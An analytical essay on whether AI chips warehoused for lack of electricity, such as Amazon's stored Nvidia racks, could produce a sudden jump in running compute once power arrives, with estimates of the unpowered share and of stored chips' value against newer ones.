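# Power Shortages, Idle AI Chips and the Risk of a Sudden Compute Overhang

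## What a compute overhang is and how a power shortage could create one

A compute overhang is a stock of computing power that could be put to use for AI much faster than new computing power normally arrives. Researchers have discussed the idea since at least 2010, mostly in connection with software breakthroughs or a pause in AI development. An electricity shortage could also create one. AI companies sometimes receive specialised chips before they have anywhere to plug them in. If many chips pile up and the power then arrives, the computing power in use could rise quickly. Some people worry that the abilities of AI systems would jump too, leaving developers and governments little time to react.

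Some chips are already waiting for power. Amazon has been keeping racks of Nvidia chips in warehouses because some of its American sites lack the power to run them, according to internal emails seen by Business Insider and described in TechSpot's *"Dark GPUs" at Amazon show the limits of the AI buildout* (2026). TechRadar reported that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, spoke on a podcast of "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in". The fuller quotation in Techzine's *Satya Nadella* shows that he first described this as a risk for companies that build too slowly, then said it was his problem today.

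### Chips, buildings and electricity

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for the calculations AI systems need. Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs are the best-known kinds. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a proposed treaty text, also counts chips intended for other uses if they can be effectively repurposed. Accelerators differ greatly in speed, so analysts often count them in H100-equivalents, each equal to the capacity of one Nvidia H100. The proposed treaty, for example, applies the term "covered chip cluster" to any group of chips above 16 H100-equivalents.

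An accelerator can't be used without a building to house it. Accelerators sit together in racks that draw a lot of electricity continuously. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Nadella said that Microsoft lacked "warm shells". Techzine explains that shells are empty data-center buildings that already have the necessary infrastructure, such as power.

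The same accelerators can be used for training and inference. Training builds a model from data, often with thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, and one copy needs far fewer chips. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) treats a lab's compute as a single pool divided among serving customers, making models stronger and making them safer. A chip used for one of these is unavailable for the others, so chips that gain power need not go into training at all.

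Delivered compute is the capacity of all the accelerators that buyers have received, whether or not they are switched on. Running compute is the part that is installed, powered and able to work. A stored accelerator has reached its buyer but cannot run because its site lacks power or is unfinished. The unpowered share, *u*, is the fraction of delivered compute that is in stored accelerators. Energisation is when a site first receives electricity at the scale it needs, and release means switching on stored accelerators once they have power. Releasing them all at once would multiply running compute by 1/(1 − *u*), which is 1.5 if a third of delivered compute is stored and 2 if half is.

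### Four meanings of "overhang"

The term "compute overhang" has no agreed definition, which often causes confusion. An early use comes from a 2010 talk by Anders Sandberg and Carl Shulman, which Sandberg summarised in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010). If hardware is what holds AI back, the first human-level system will need about as much computing as its makers can afford, leaving little for extra copies. If software is the obstacle, hardware will keep improving beyond what human-level AI needs, and when somebody writes the right program there will be enough capacity to run many copies, or faster or larger ones, straight away. Sandberg and Shulman concluded that an early breakthrough should lead to fairly gradual growth and a late one to a very sharp rise.

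*Hardware overhang*, a reference page from the AI forecasting group AI Impacts, also defines the term as a situation in which enough hardware to run many powerful systems already exists when the software arrives. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the idea to a wider audience. The idea is relevant to takeoff speed, which is how fast AI capabilities, or their effects, grow around and after the point where AI matches human experts. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) lists abundant hardware as one of three routes to a "hard" takeoff, one too fast for people to keep up with. In the model's "soft" counterpart, the hardware available to the AI increases gradually.

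*Critique of Superintelligence Part 2* objects to Bostrom's version on the grounds that developers would already be running any promising AI on nearly all the hardware they could plausibly get, since doing otherwise would mean giving up potential profit. This objection seems right for hardware that owners leave idle by choice, but a power shortage could idle chips that their owners badly want to use. The same profit motive will still lead those owners to try hard to avoid having idle chips in the first place.

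Zach Stein-Perlman uses the word differently in AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang*, to mean how much more capable leading labs could make their systems in a short time, mainly through bigger training runs, if they chose to and no rule stopped them. He suggests measuring it in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). On this definition, the world's total supply of chips matters less than how much a leading lab could scale up its next training run.

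People also use "overhang" for what happens when hardware keeps improving while AI development stands still, a possibility central to the dispute over pausing AI. In Gan's scenario, two countries pause, but their compute keeps doubling every six months, reaching 16 times the original amount after two years. If a country six months behind secretly resumed work at the start of the pause, it would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier. If it resumed two years later, it would need 5.74 months. Sixteen times the compute cuts the catch-up time only by about half, partly because Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace of research.

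Finally, new algorithms can create an overhang. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* applies the term to cases in which new algorithms get much more out of existing computers than earlier algorithms did. This kind of overhang doesn't require additional chips or electricity.

A lab can have a large overhang in one sense and none in another. A reader commenting on Stein-Perlman's post guessed that GPT-4 took about 10,000 GPUs to train and could run on about 8. Suppose a lab owns exactly 10,000 of these GPUs and used them all to train such a model. When training ends, it can run 1,250 copies, which is a large overhang in Bostrom's sense. It has no overhang in Stein-Perlman's sense because it has no more chips to add to a larger training run. If its researchers then find a way to run the model on 4 chips, the lab can run 2,500 copies but still has no spare chips for a larger training run. The algorithmic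 overhang shrinks because one fewer improvement remains to be found.

If the same lab had 5,000 more chips in a warehouse without power, *u* would be one third. Powering them would let the lab run 50% more copies and make its largest training run 50% larger, but it wouldn't improve the algorithms. A power overhang therefore increases the first two kinds together, by the same factor.

It also differs from a pause in that a lab short of electricity keeps training models on the chips it can run. Stein-Perlman doubts that a lab could catch up fully after a pause, partly because a very large training run goes better if the lab did one a tenth of the size a year earlier. A lab waiting for power still gets much of that practice, so this obstacle is weaker.

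### The argument in four steps

The case for expecting a jump after a power shortage runs as follows.

1. **Chips pile up.** Buyers receive accelerators faster than they can power them, for long enough to build a large stock.
2. **The chips keep their value.** When power arrives, the stored accelerators are still worth running.
3. **Owners switch them on close together.** The release is fast compared with the normal growth of running compute.
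4. **The added compute becomes capability.** More running chips lead to markedly more capable AI, and soon.

Stein-Perlman writes in an AI Impacts post that a government limit on training leads to rapid progress later if and only if the limit ends suddenly and progress can largely catch up to where it would have been. These conditions correspond to the last two steps above. An overhang caused by a power shortage also requires the first two, because it depends on particular chips that somebody has already bought and that age while idle.

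Waiting chips alone do not create a pile-up, and a high unpowered share can be a side effect of fast growth. Suppose delivered compute grows at a steady rate *g* and every chip waits for a time *w* before it runs. Running compute then follows the same curve as delivered compute, delayed by *w*, and the unpowered share stays constant at 1 − e^(−*gw*). If compute doubles every six months, as in Gan's scenario, a routine three-month wait puts 29% of delivered compute in storage. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a much slower illustrative growth rate for effective physical compute, 0.25 a year, at which the same wait would put only 6% in storage.

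The same arithmetic limits the size of the jump. If the three-month wait vanished overnight, running compute would gain three months of growth and reach the level it would have had without any wait, assuming the same deliveries. A larger jump requires a longer wait, which means deliveries must keep exceeding new powered sites month after month.

Buyers may not let that happen. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that through 2028 American data-center developers will have around a third less electricity than they would need to run the chips the bank expects to be sold. Those chips do not exist yet, and buyers who expect a shortage can order fewer. Bryant similarly warns that the stock market's expectations for chip shipments could prove too optimistic. Owners can also replace old chips in powered buildings with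 new ones, a workaround he attributes to the research firm BloombergNEF. This does leave some chips idle, but they are the older and less efficient ones.

The stored chips must also still be worth running when power arrives. Bryant thinks the big technology companies probably do not want to warehouse chips that risk becoming outdated. While power remains scarce, a company with a newly powered site has reason to fill it with whichever chips do the most computation per watt, and after a long delay those may be newer than the ones in the warehouse. In that case, the company would use the stored chips only if it had enough power to run both.

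The release also has to be quick. Connecting one site to power allows the use of only the chips that can go there, and workers still have to install and connect them. If sites come online one after another over several years, the stock of idle chips shrinks as part of ordinary growth, possibly without anyone noticing. A large, sudden release would happen only if a few sites held much of the stock or if a common obstacle disappeared for many sites at about the same time.

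To relate compute to capability, *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* compares the effective compute that the available infrastructure can support, *C*_phys, with the compute that a given capability requires, *C*_req. Developers can deploy the capability only when *C*_phys is at least as large as *C*_req. A release raises *C*_phys, so it could let developers deploy systems that the software already allows but the infrastructure could not support. It does much less if the main obstacle is a lack of ideas, data or time for experiments. Because the same chips can serve customers, a company with a backlog of paying users may also gain revenue from a release but barely improve its models.

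The conclusion depends on all four steps. Idle chips must accumulate, and they must still be useful when they are switched on. If they come online slowly, the added compute looks like normal growth. If they come online quickly but are used to serve customers, they change how many people can use AI more than what AI can do. The first two steps also conflict, because a longer shortage leaves more chips idle but gives them more time to become obsolete.

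### Idle chips that electricity would not free

Many reports of idle AI chips have nothing to do with a lack of power. Plenty of chips are switched on but do less work than they could. *Data centers use as little as 60% of power consumed* (Cawley, 2026) reports Nvidia figures showing that as little as 60% of the power data centers consume goes to actual AI work, while failures and restarts account for 10%. *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) gives a far more dramatic figure for company-owned chips, but it is an opinion piece and the number deserves caution. Better software, scheduling or maintenance would get more out of these chips. A low average rate of use also does not mean that whole chips are free, and spare minutes scattered across thousands of machines are hard to combine into a training run.

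Other chips could sit idle because nobody wants to rent them, but there is little sign of that at present. Bryant describes SpaceX as renting out computing capacity "at astronomical rates", and Nadella told his podcast hosts that the problem was power, not a glut of compute. The nearest recent example comes from trade policy. In 2025 new American export rules stranded Nvidia's stock of H20 chips, which were meant for customers in China, and more power would not have put them to use. Supply-chain experts who spoke to Fortune (2025) suspected that the chips would end up as waste, because repurposing, retesting and requalifying them would cost too much compared with other opportunities.

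Only chips that are waiting for power, or for a powered building, count toward *u*. Chips can also leave *u* without ever running, if they wait so long that nobody wants them. An estimate that counts all idle chips will overstate how much compute new electricity could release.

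## Why accelerators wait for power, and how many do

### Different lead times

A company can buy AI chips much faster than it can get a new electricity supply. Amazon typically buys servers and network equipment "a few months" before a data center enters service, according to managers cited by Bryant. A spokesman for the developer Digital Realty, quoted in *Data centers in Nvidia's hometown stand empty awaiting power* (Gittelsohn and Ma, 2025), considers a three-year wait for electricity typical of most of the United States. In northern Virginia, which has the world's largest concentration of data centers, some large projects wait up to seven years.

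Mytton points out in *AI's power problem* that grid operators are cautious about changing the network because they have a duty to keep supplying their existing customers. Data-center operators, however, want new capacity as soon as their customers ask for it.

Electrical equipment is slow to arrive too. Most critical items still take more than a year, according to *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). Suppliers quote three to five years for one kind of bushing, a small part that can delay delivery of a whole high-voltage transformer. GE Vernova, Hitachi Energy and Mitsubishi Electric have three to four years of orders for their main equipment lines. New factories will help, but a plant Hitachi Energy announced in September 2025 will probably not open until 2028.

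Developers can avoid the grid by generating electricity on site, but gas turbines also have lead times of several years, and they need a supply of gas. Oracle planned to use turbines at Project Jupiter, its planned campus in New Mexico. After trouble with air permits, it withdrew the turbine applications in April 2026 and applied to use fuel cells instead. The fuel cells also need gas, and as of June the pipeline that would bring it still lacked federal approval. Knuhtsen and colleagues now expect first power in 2029. Oracle had told investors that it would deliver the campus to its customer in the first half of 2027.

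Getting from a land purchase to a finished data center can take more than four years, though the building sometimes goes up quickly. At a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius, the developer finished the shell fast but then fell behind on cooling and electrical work. By mid-December 2025, the site had roughly 25 MW running, against a year-end target of 100 MW. Labor can also be short. According to 龙, in *媒体爆料：连亚马逊云都“缺电”，数十亿英伟达芯片堆在仓库积灰*, a Chinese account of Business Insider's reporting on Amazon, the company couldn't find enough plumbers and electricians in West Texas, so it paid to house workers for the two or three years until the project was finished.

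Chips have the shortest lead time, so a buyer can order them last, to fit the site's expected opening date. If the servers arrive three months before that date and the site opens six months late, a modest delay for a construction project, they wait nine months, which is a long time in the life of a chip.

### Why buyers take chips early

Buyers could avoid some of this waiting by taking delivery later, but Amazon now takes ownership of racks earlier. It used to pay for them after installing them, which left its suppliers to finance the equipment in the meantime. Under a new process called Early Rack Receipt, it takes ownership before the racks reach a data center. SecurityDog (2026) reports in *Amazon lagert Nvidia-Racks zwischen, was bremst die Rechenzentren?* that Amazon made the change because other customers might otherwise get the scarce hardware.

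Buyers of electrical equipment behave similarly. Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard that companies ordering on-site power systems now commonly pay 10 to 15% up front to hold a place in the queue. If a buyer drops out, the manufacturer gives its slot to the next one. A cloud company that turned down Nvidia racks because a building was late could likewise lose its place and have no chips when the building was ready.

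A data center with power but no chips can cost its owner much more than a warehouse full of unused chips. In October 2026, according to 龙, an index of short-term rents for Nvidia's B200 chip stood at $6.01 per chip per hour. At that price, a rack of 72 chips would bring in about $312,000 a month. Where's Your Ed At's *The AI Industry Is Lying To You* assumes that such a rack costs $3 million. At 8% a year, interest on that amount is $20,000 a month. Leaving a rack's worth of powered space empty for one month would therefore cost as much in lost rent as fifteen months of interest on a stored rack.

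This comparison makes early buying look better than it is, because it assumes that customers rent every chip for every hour and ignores both running costs and the value chips lose in storage. If that lost value came to another $50,000 a month, one month of missed rent would equal the cost of just over four months of storage instead of fifteen. A buyer who expects a site to get power within the next few months would still have good reason to keep the chips nearby.

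Contracts can add to the pressure to have chips ready when a site gets power, because a shortage could cost a company more than some lost rent. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, has an internal dashboard called "Secured Power at Risk" that tracks, among other things, agreements under which the company can lose its grid allocation if a project misses its milestones. Bryant describes a $44.6 billion contract for the London startup Nscale to supply computing to Anthropic, which may be able to end the contract if Nscale misses its delivery dates.

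A company can do this only up to a point. Amazon's free cash flow was minus $7.6 billion over the twelve months to the end of June 2026, and Prasad Kalyanaraman, who runs its AI infrastructure, expects it to stay negative for the next couple of years. Most buyers have less money than Amazon. The main reason for taking chips early also disappears if chips become easy to get.

### Is power the scarcest input?

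A shortage of electricity makes the stock of unused chips grow only if chips arrive faster than powered space. Suppose buyers receive 100,000 accelerators a month and new sites can take 80,000. The stock grows by 20,000 a month. Suppose a shortage of memory, which every accelerator needs, then cuts deliveries to 70,000. The new sites can take all of these and another 10,000 from storage, so the stock shrinks even though electricity is no easier to get.

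The scarcest input has changed before, and remarks by technology executives collected by the investor Tunguz show how quickly. In February 2025 Sam Altman said that OpenAI was out of GPUs. By October, Nadella said he had chips but nowhere to plug them in. In February 2026 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google's parent company, named power, land and the supply chain as constraints. Tunguz adds that memory and ordinary processors are also in short supply.

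Morgan Stanley's analysts think power is now a tighter limit than chip supply. Bryant quotes them as saying "there are more semiconductors being built than there are places to put them". He also cites the research firm Currence, which found that half of the large data-center projects announced for 2026 had not broken ground. First-time developers account for almost half of the capacity in the American data-center pipeline, according to BloombergNEF, so more delays seem likely.

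Knuhtsen and colleagues at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that tracks sites through satellite images and local filings, think that reports of delays are greatly exaggerated. In the six months to June 2026, their forecast of how much capacity the largest cloud companies would build for themselves in North America by the end of the year changed by about 1%, and their forecast for capacity in rented buildings changed by less than 5%. They trace the claim that half of 2026 capacity faced delay or cancellation to data from Sightline Climate, which expected about 12 GW to open during the year but found only about 5 GW under construction. By SemiAnalysis's count, the two largest cloud companies alone had more than that under construction.

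In their view, most of the missing projects had only been announced, and nobody should have expected them to open in 2026. By April, requests to connect large users to the Texas grid had passed 410 GW, nearly five times the state's record demand. Knuhtsen and colleagues consider 311 GW of that to be "phantom" data-center demand.

In the December 2025 newsletter *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and three colleagues at the research group Epoch AI argue that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Developers have a strong incentive to find power outside the grid. SemiAnalysis counts 75 GW of binding orders for on-site power for AI, though it expects only about 3 GW to be operating by the end of 2026.

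SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts, so it has an interest in defending them, but its criticism of the headline figure is persuasive. A speculative project that never gets a building permit leaves no chips idle, because nobody has ordered any for it. A site like the one in New Jersey matters more because a customer is waiting to use it and has probably arranged for chips.

The two sides also measure different things. Knuhtsen and colleagues compare new sites with their own earlier forecasts, while Morgan Stanley compares the available electricity with the chips it expects Nvidia and others to sell. If data centers opened on schedule but chips arrived faster, the stock of idle chips could still grow. An accurate construction forecast therefore doesn't rule out a buildup, though it makes the most dramatic accounts of one less likely.

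The answer may well differ between companies, and between sites within the same company. Amazon can have racks waiting for power in one state while its powered space sits empty in another. Each company's reports are therefore worth looking at separately.

### Microsoft's chips

Nadella made his remark about unusable chips on the BG2 podcast in the autumn of 2025. He also said that Microsoft was "not chip supply constrained", Notebookcheck reported. He did not say how many chips the company was unable to use. At about the same time, Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood, abandoned her forecast that supply constraints would ease in the fiscal year to June 2026, according to Directions on Microsoft (2025).

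Microsoft caused some of this shortage itself. Early in 2025 it paused several data-center projects because Hood worried about building too much, and many of its executives later regretted the decision. Bloomberg reported this in September 2026, as summarised by 李 in *算力短缺倒逼AI基建扩张，微软拟将数据中心容量提高两倍至38GW*. Companies that kept building may have had fewer chips in storage, so Nadella's remark is weak evidence about the industry as a whole.

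The best available count of Microsoft's chips comes from the Guardian, which used internal documents to report in August 2026 that Microsoft had about 2.2 million accelerators installed at mid-year. Microsoft rejected the estimates as inaccurate, according to eWeek's *Microsoft AI Power Bottleneck Raises Risks for Azure Growth* (2026). Ed Zitron, a prominent critic of the AI industry who worked on the investigation, later published more of the data. His *Where're All The AI Chips?* (2026) puts the chips at 1.993 GW and about $50 billion. Most are H100s and H200s, which predate the current Blackwell generation.

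Bloomberg's report gives a similar figure for power. About 2 GW of Microsoft's roughly 12 GW of data-center capacity serves AI chips. The total excludes capacity that Microsoft rents from neoclouds, which are specialised AI cloud companies such as CoreWeave.

Zitron believes that most of the GPUs in the buildout are sitting in inventory, partly because Microsoft has only 2 GW for AI despite repeatedly announcing gigawatts of new capacity, including one gigawatt in each of three consecutive quarters. But Microsoft also needs a lot of capacity for ordinary servers. Its new data center near Atlanta, for example, should add about 300 MW this year, mainly for general-purpose processors. Microsoft expects AI chips to use only about a third of its capacity even in 2032. The gap between 12 GW and 2 GW could therefore exist without any GPUs in warehouses.

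The count of 2.2 million doesn't reveal Microsoft's unpowered share either, because it covers only installed chips. The share also depends on how many chips Microsoft has received, and the company does not disclose how many GPUs it owns. If all the uninstalled chips were waiting for power, *u* would be 20% if Microsoft had received 2.75 million chips and about 4% if it had received 2.3 million.

### Empty buildings and full warehouses

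In Santa Clara, California, two finished data centers, each designed for 48 MW, stood empty in November 2025 because the city's utility could not supply enough electricity. Digital Realty had applied to build one of them in 2019, and Stack Infrastructure had sought planning approval for its building in 2021. The utility expects to complete a $450 million upgrade in 2028.

These buildings show how long a lack of power can delay a site, but Gittelsohn and Ma do not report any chips waiting to go into them. Long, predictable delays probably strand fewer chips than short, unexpected ones, because tenants have time to send their servers elsewhere. The buildings are also small compared with the new AI campuses, and they suit customers who need computers close to a city, such as high-frequency traders.

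Amazon's warehoused racks are the clearest evidence of stored chips. In August 2026 emails, which Business Insider reported on in October, Amazon expected to receive about $5 billion worth of Nvidia's GB300 racks in August through Early Rack Receipt, and about $3 billion worth each month after that. At $3 million a rack, that is roughly 1,700 racks (120,000 GPUs) in August and 1,000 racks (72,000 GPUs) in each later month.

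TechSpot reports that Amazon told Business Insider it is "best business practice" to keep finished hardware near the sites where it will be installed, and that Amazon denied lacking a workable plan for installing the racks. But in one of the emails, a team complained that it had no clear forecast for getting the racks into data centers. Both statements could be true if Amazon had an overall plan but this team could not tell when its racks would be installed.

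The value of the racks in storage depends on the delivery rate, which the emails give, and on how long each rack stays in the warehouse. At $3 billion a month, an average stay of one month would keep $3 billion worth of racks in storage, and an average of six months would keep $18 billion worth. If the forecasts were accurate, Amazon received about $14 billion worth of racks this way from August through November, so at most that much could have built up in that time. Some of these racks probably went into powered buildings within weeks.

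Amazon says it is still short of computing capacity. Kalyanaraman promised the chief executive in 2023 that AWS would no longer be short by 2027, but the company now expects demand to exceed supply that year too. Amazon would therefore probably use the stored racks quickly once they had power.

### How many GPUs are in warehouses?

Zitron has made the boldest estimate of the total. In *Where Are All The Data Centers?*, published on Where's Your Ed At, he starts from three million Blackwell GPUs and writes that he does not believe more than one million are in operation, which would mean that two million are in warehouses. At $3 million for a rack of 72, those two million would be worth about $83 billion. A stockpile worth $200 billion would require 4.8 million GPUs at the same price, which is more than his starting total.

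Company accounts can seem to support larger sums. A company usually records the cost of an asset it has paid for but not yet put to use under "construction in progress". It starts to depreciate the asset, or spread its cost over its working life, only once the asset enters service. Zitron argues that $800 billion of capital spending has yet to truly enter depreciation. If a quarter of that were for chips, it would amount to $200 billion of chips.

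But such a total doesn't show how much was spent on chips, because construction in progress also includes half-finished buildings, substations, cooling plants and backup generators. Chips make up most of the cost of a completed AI data center. Zitron's figures for Microsoft imply about $25 million of GPUs per megawatt, while Digital Realty's fully equipped American buildings cost about $13 million per megawatt. However, chips go in last, so a site halfway through construction may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars without containing any.

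The accounts can also mislead in the other direction. In October the Financial Times reported that Amazon was trying to sell about $8 billion worth of Nvidia chips to a separate company and rent them back. Such a sale could take the chips off Amazon's balance sheet without anyone moving them.

Subtracting the number of chips running from the number sold avoids the problem with buildings, but it treats every chip that is not yet running as if it were in a warehouse. Even without a power shortage, chips take time to start running after they are sold. Nvidia sells many of its chips to manufacturers that build them into servers, which then travel to a data center, where workers install and test them.

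By a rough calculation, these steps could account for almost half of Zitron's two million chips. If Nvidia sold three million Blackwell GPUs over 18 months, with sales rising steadily from zero, the last three months account for 31% of sales, or about 920,000 chips. If an average chip takes three months to get from sale to operation even when power is available, about that many chips would not yet be running. That would leave about 1.1 million of the two million to explain, worth some $45 billion. If Zitron also missed half a million GPUs that are already running, the remainder falls to about 580,000, worth $24 billion.

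Such chips would be easy to miss. GPUs are spread across many companies and countries, and outsiders often can't tell which halls of a half-finished campus have power. Zitron says Microsoft's Fairwater data centers are "open" only in the sense that some of the buildings are on. According to eWeek, the first facility in Wisconsin became fully operational in June 2026, and a second next to it should open in 2028.

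Zitron also writes that Nvidia's revenue growth comes almost entirely from speculative purchases of GPUs that take years to install. If deliveries double every year, an average wait of two years would leave 75% of delivered compute unused. But an average wait of years seems very unlikely. The delays that Knuhtsen and colleagues describe at advanced projects mostly last months, with Project Jupiter a notable exception. They also found many sites on time, and their forecast that CoreWeave would have 1.7 GW of active power by the end of 2026 matched the company's own guidance.

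### Why Epoch AI's 30 GW does not settle the question

The share of AI chips without power would be much easier to estimate if someone had measured how much electricity the world's AI chips can get. One well-known figure looks like such a measurement. Epoch AI puts the total power capacity of AI data centers at about 30 GW in the last quarter of 2025, roughly the peak demand of New York State.

However, Epoch AI calculates this figure from sales. It multiplies the number of chips of each type sold since 2022 by the chip's maximum rated power, then multiplies the result by 2.5 to allow for servers, networking, cooling and other equipment. The total is the power that all of these chips would need if they ran at full load at the same time. A chip in a warehouse adds as much to it as one in a working data center, so the figure would still be 30 GW if half of the chips had never been switched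 on.

Comparing this with an independent estimate of connected power could help. If AI data centers had only 24 GW of the 30 GW needed, for instance, the 6 GW gap would suggest that 20% of the chips, measured by electricity, lacked power. But a small error in the calculation could produce the same gap. Epoch bases its multiplier of 2.5 on data centers that use one Nvidia system, and other facilities will differ. With a multiplier of 2, the chips would need only 24 GW, and the gap would disappear.

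Comparing two power estimates for Microsoft's 2.2 million chips could lead someone to conclude that half of them had no electricity, even though the Guardian described all of them as installed. An H100 has a maximum rating of 700 watts, so by Epoch's method 2.2 million of them would need about 3.9 GW. Zitron's figure for Microsoft's chips is 1.993 GW. He may be leaving out cooling and other equipment, or the count may include many chips that use less power.

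Epoch's figure is also uncertain because it extrapolates some sales for the last quarter of 2025 and may include chips that have been sold but not yet delivered. These problems matter little for comparing AI with New York State, but they matter a great deal for estimating the difference between two large numbers.

### Unsold servers and falling rents

In mid-October 2026, customers seemed to want every working chip they could get. The B200 rental index was close to its March record of $6.11 and about 40% above its January low. A Goldman Sachs trader quoted by 龙 noted that rents were holding steady even for the much older A100. Customers can't rent chips that are sitting in warehouses, so high rents are consistent with a power shortage.

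By late November, the market had changed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a "sudden overhang of supply", meaning more chips on offer than customers wanted at the going price. Rents on multi-year contracts for some of Nvidia's most advanced server chips had fallen by 30 to 40% within weeks, according to 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), which summarises the report. SpaceX cut its price for small groups of Blackwell chips from about $15 per chip per hour to between $10 and $12. Short-term rents fell less, with the rent for a B200 on the rental platform Ornn dropping by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November.

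New American export controls explain part of the fall, because they left more chips available in the United States, at least for a while. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, links this to limits on Chinese companies' remote use of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia, and also reports that Anthropic was returning chips. Some AI startups had rented more than they needed, and brokers told The Information in early December that these startups were quietly trying to pass their servers on to others.

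Chips like these may sit idle in buildings with plenty of electricity, so they don't count toward *u*. If rents keep falling, weak demand could come to idle more chips than a lack of power does.

The other two causes that 财联社 lists are higher financing costs and delays in building data centers. A company with nowhere to put its servers orders fewer of them, and the seller is left with unsold stock. Power is the underlying problem, though this looks like weak demand. No buyer has received these servers, so they are not part of delivered compute and *u* leaves them out. They could still add to an overhang, because they could be put to use quickly if power arrived.

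Demand has not fallen evenly, either. Elon Musk confirmed SpaceX's price cut but said that prices were still rising for large clusters, which companies use to train big models. Buyers may have too many small groups of chips and too few large, powered sites. In that case, stored racks that could fill a large site would remain valuable, and scattered spare servers would be a poor substitute for them.

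The fall in rents also weakens the case for taking chips early. If Amazon can get racks whenever it wants them, it has little reason to pay for them months ahead. The stock of chips waiting for power could then stop growing well before the power shortage ends.

### Plausible values for the unpowered share

Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the unpowered share, and the evidence is too thin for a firm range. It does allow a rough check on how large the share could be at Amazon, which is known to store chips. The check assumes that Amazon's running accelerators are worth about $50 billion, Zitron's figure for Microsoft. If its GB300 racks wait three months on average, Amazon would have $9 billion worth in storage, or about 15% of the total by value. If all $14 billion worth of the racks it expected from August through November were still in storage, the share would be 22%. The share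 of compute would be somewhat higher, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

Amazon's fleet could easily be larger than this, which would lower the percentages. Other companies may also store far fewer chips than Amazon. But Amazon may have had racks in storage before August, and other companies may have stored chips that no leak has revealed.

The table gives three illustrative values. The waiting times assume that delivered compute doubles every eight months. This is roughly what would happen if each year the electricity used by AI chips doubled and their efficiency improved by 40%. Epoch AI gives these rates for the power needed to train leading models and for the efficiency of AI hardware.

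| Unpowered share (*u*) | Average wait across all chips | Running compute after a full release |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 months | 1.11 times as much |
| 25% | 3.3 months | 1.33 times as much |
| 50% | 8 months | 2 times as much |

A worldwide share of accelerators waiting for power between 10% and 25% seems to fit the evidence better than one near 50%, and the share could be below 10% if most companies install their chips promptly. To reach 50%, a company with $50 billion in running chips would need another $50 billion in storage. At the rate in Amazon's emails, the company would have to take deliveries for 16 months without switching on any of the new racks.

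## What a stored accelerator is worth when power arrives

An accelerator that has spent two years in a warehouse still works as well as it did when it arrived, but while electricity is scarce, operators may give the available power to newer chips that do about twice as much computation per watt.

### Gains in efficiency

Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) shows the energy efficiency of the best GPUs and TPUs doubling about every two years. Two years of 40% gains multiply efficiency by 1.4 × 1.4 = 1.96, so a megawatt powering two-year-old chips yields 1/1.96, or 51%, of the computation that current chips would produce.

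Meta arrived at nearly the same ratio for two generations of Nvidia chips when it planned a 150 MW cluster. According to *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026), the site had enough power for either 108,000 H100s or 86,000 newer GB200s, and the GB200s would do 1.9 times as much work in total.

Chip efficiency improves unevenly, though. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists the peak performance per watt of five generations of TPU. It rose by only 6% between the 2021 and 2023 models, then by a factor of 5.6 with the 2025 model. Half of that jump comes from counting calculations in a less precise number format, which the 2023 chip ran no faster than the more precise one. A TPU stored from 2021 to 2023 would have been almost as efficient as its successor,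 but one stored from 2023 to 2025 would have been far less efficient.

The gap also depends on the job. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (Chung, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared Nvidia's B200 with the H100 at equal response times. The B200 used a median of 35% less energy for language models but only 4% less for generating video, and the H100 used less energy in about one in eight language-model comparisons. *CEO-DC* (2025) cites a slower trend for inference, with GPU efficiency doubling every three years. At that rate, two-year-old chips would still do 63% as much work per megawatt as new ones.

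### Old chips against new ones

Efficiency alone doesn't decide which chips get the power, because the operator has already paid for the stored ones. Let *R* be the rent that one megawatt of new chips would earn over their working life, and *r* the fraction of it that stored chips would earn from the same megawatt. Let *P* be the price of the new chips and *S* what the operator could get by selling the stored ones. If running costs are the same, buying new chips pays when

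(1 − *r*)*R* > *P* − *S*.

Otherwise the operator does better to install the stored chips.

In September 2026, an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour and a B200 for $6.75, according to 정 (2026), in *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑*. Meta's plan works out to 720 H100s or 573 GB200s per megawatt. If a GB200 rents for the same price as a B200, a megawatt of H100s would bring in $20.7 million a year and a megawatt of GB200s $33.9 million, so *r* is 0.61. At $3 million for a rack of 72, the GB200s would cost about $24 million. The extra rent of $13.2 million a year would cover that in 22 months, even if the operator got nothing for its H100s.

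An operator that expected such rents to last for several years should therefore buy new chips. If rents halved while chip prices stayed the same, the payback time would rise to more than three and a half years, and the stored chips would look much better. These calculations assume that customers rent every chip for every hour at short-term prices, so they overstate the case for new chips.

Some owners cannot sell their stored chips. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that loan agreements at CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale forbid the companies from selling GPU servers. For them *S* is zero, which makes installing the old chips more attractive.

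New chips may also be expensive or slow to arrive. In early 2026, a steep rise in memory prices made servers so expensive that some operators delayed or abandoned projects, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At the September prices, an owner who left a megawatt empty while waiting for new chips would lose $1.7 million a month in H100 rent.

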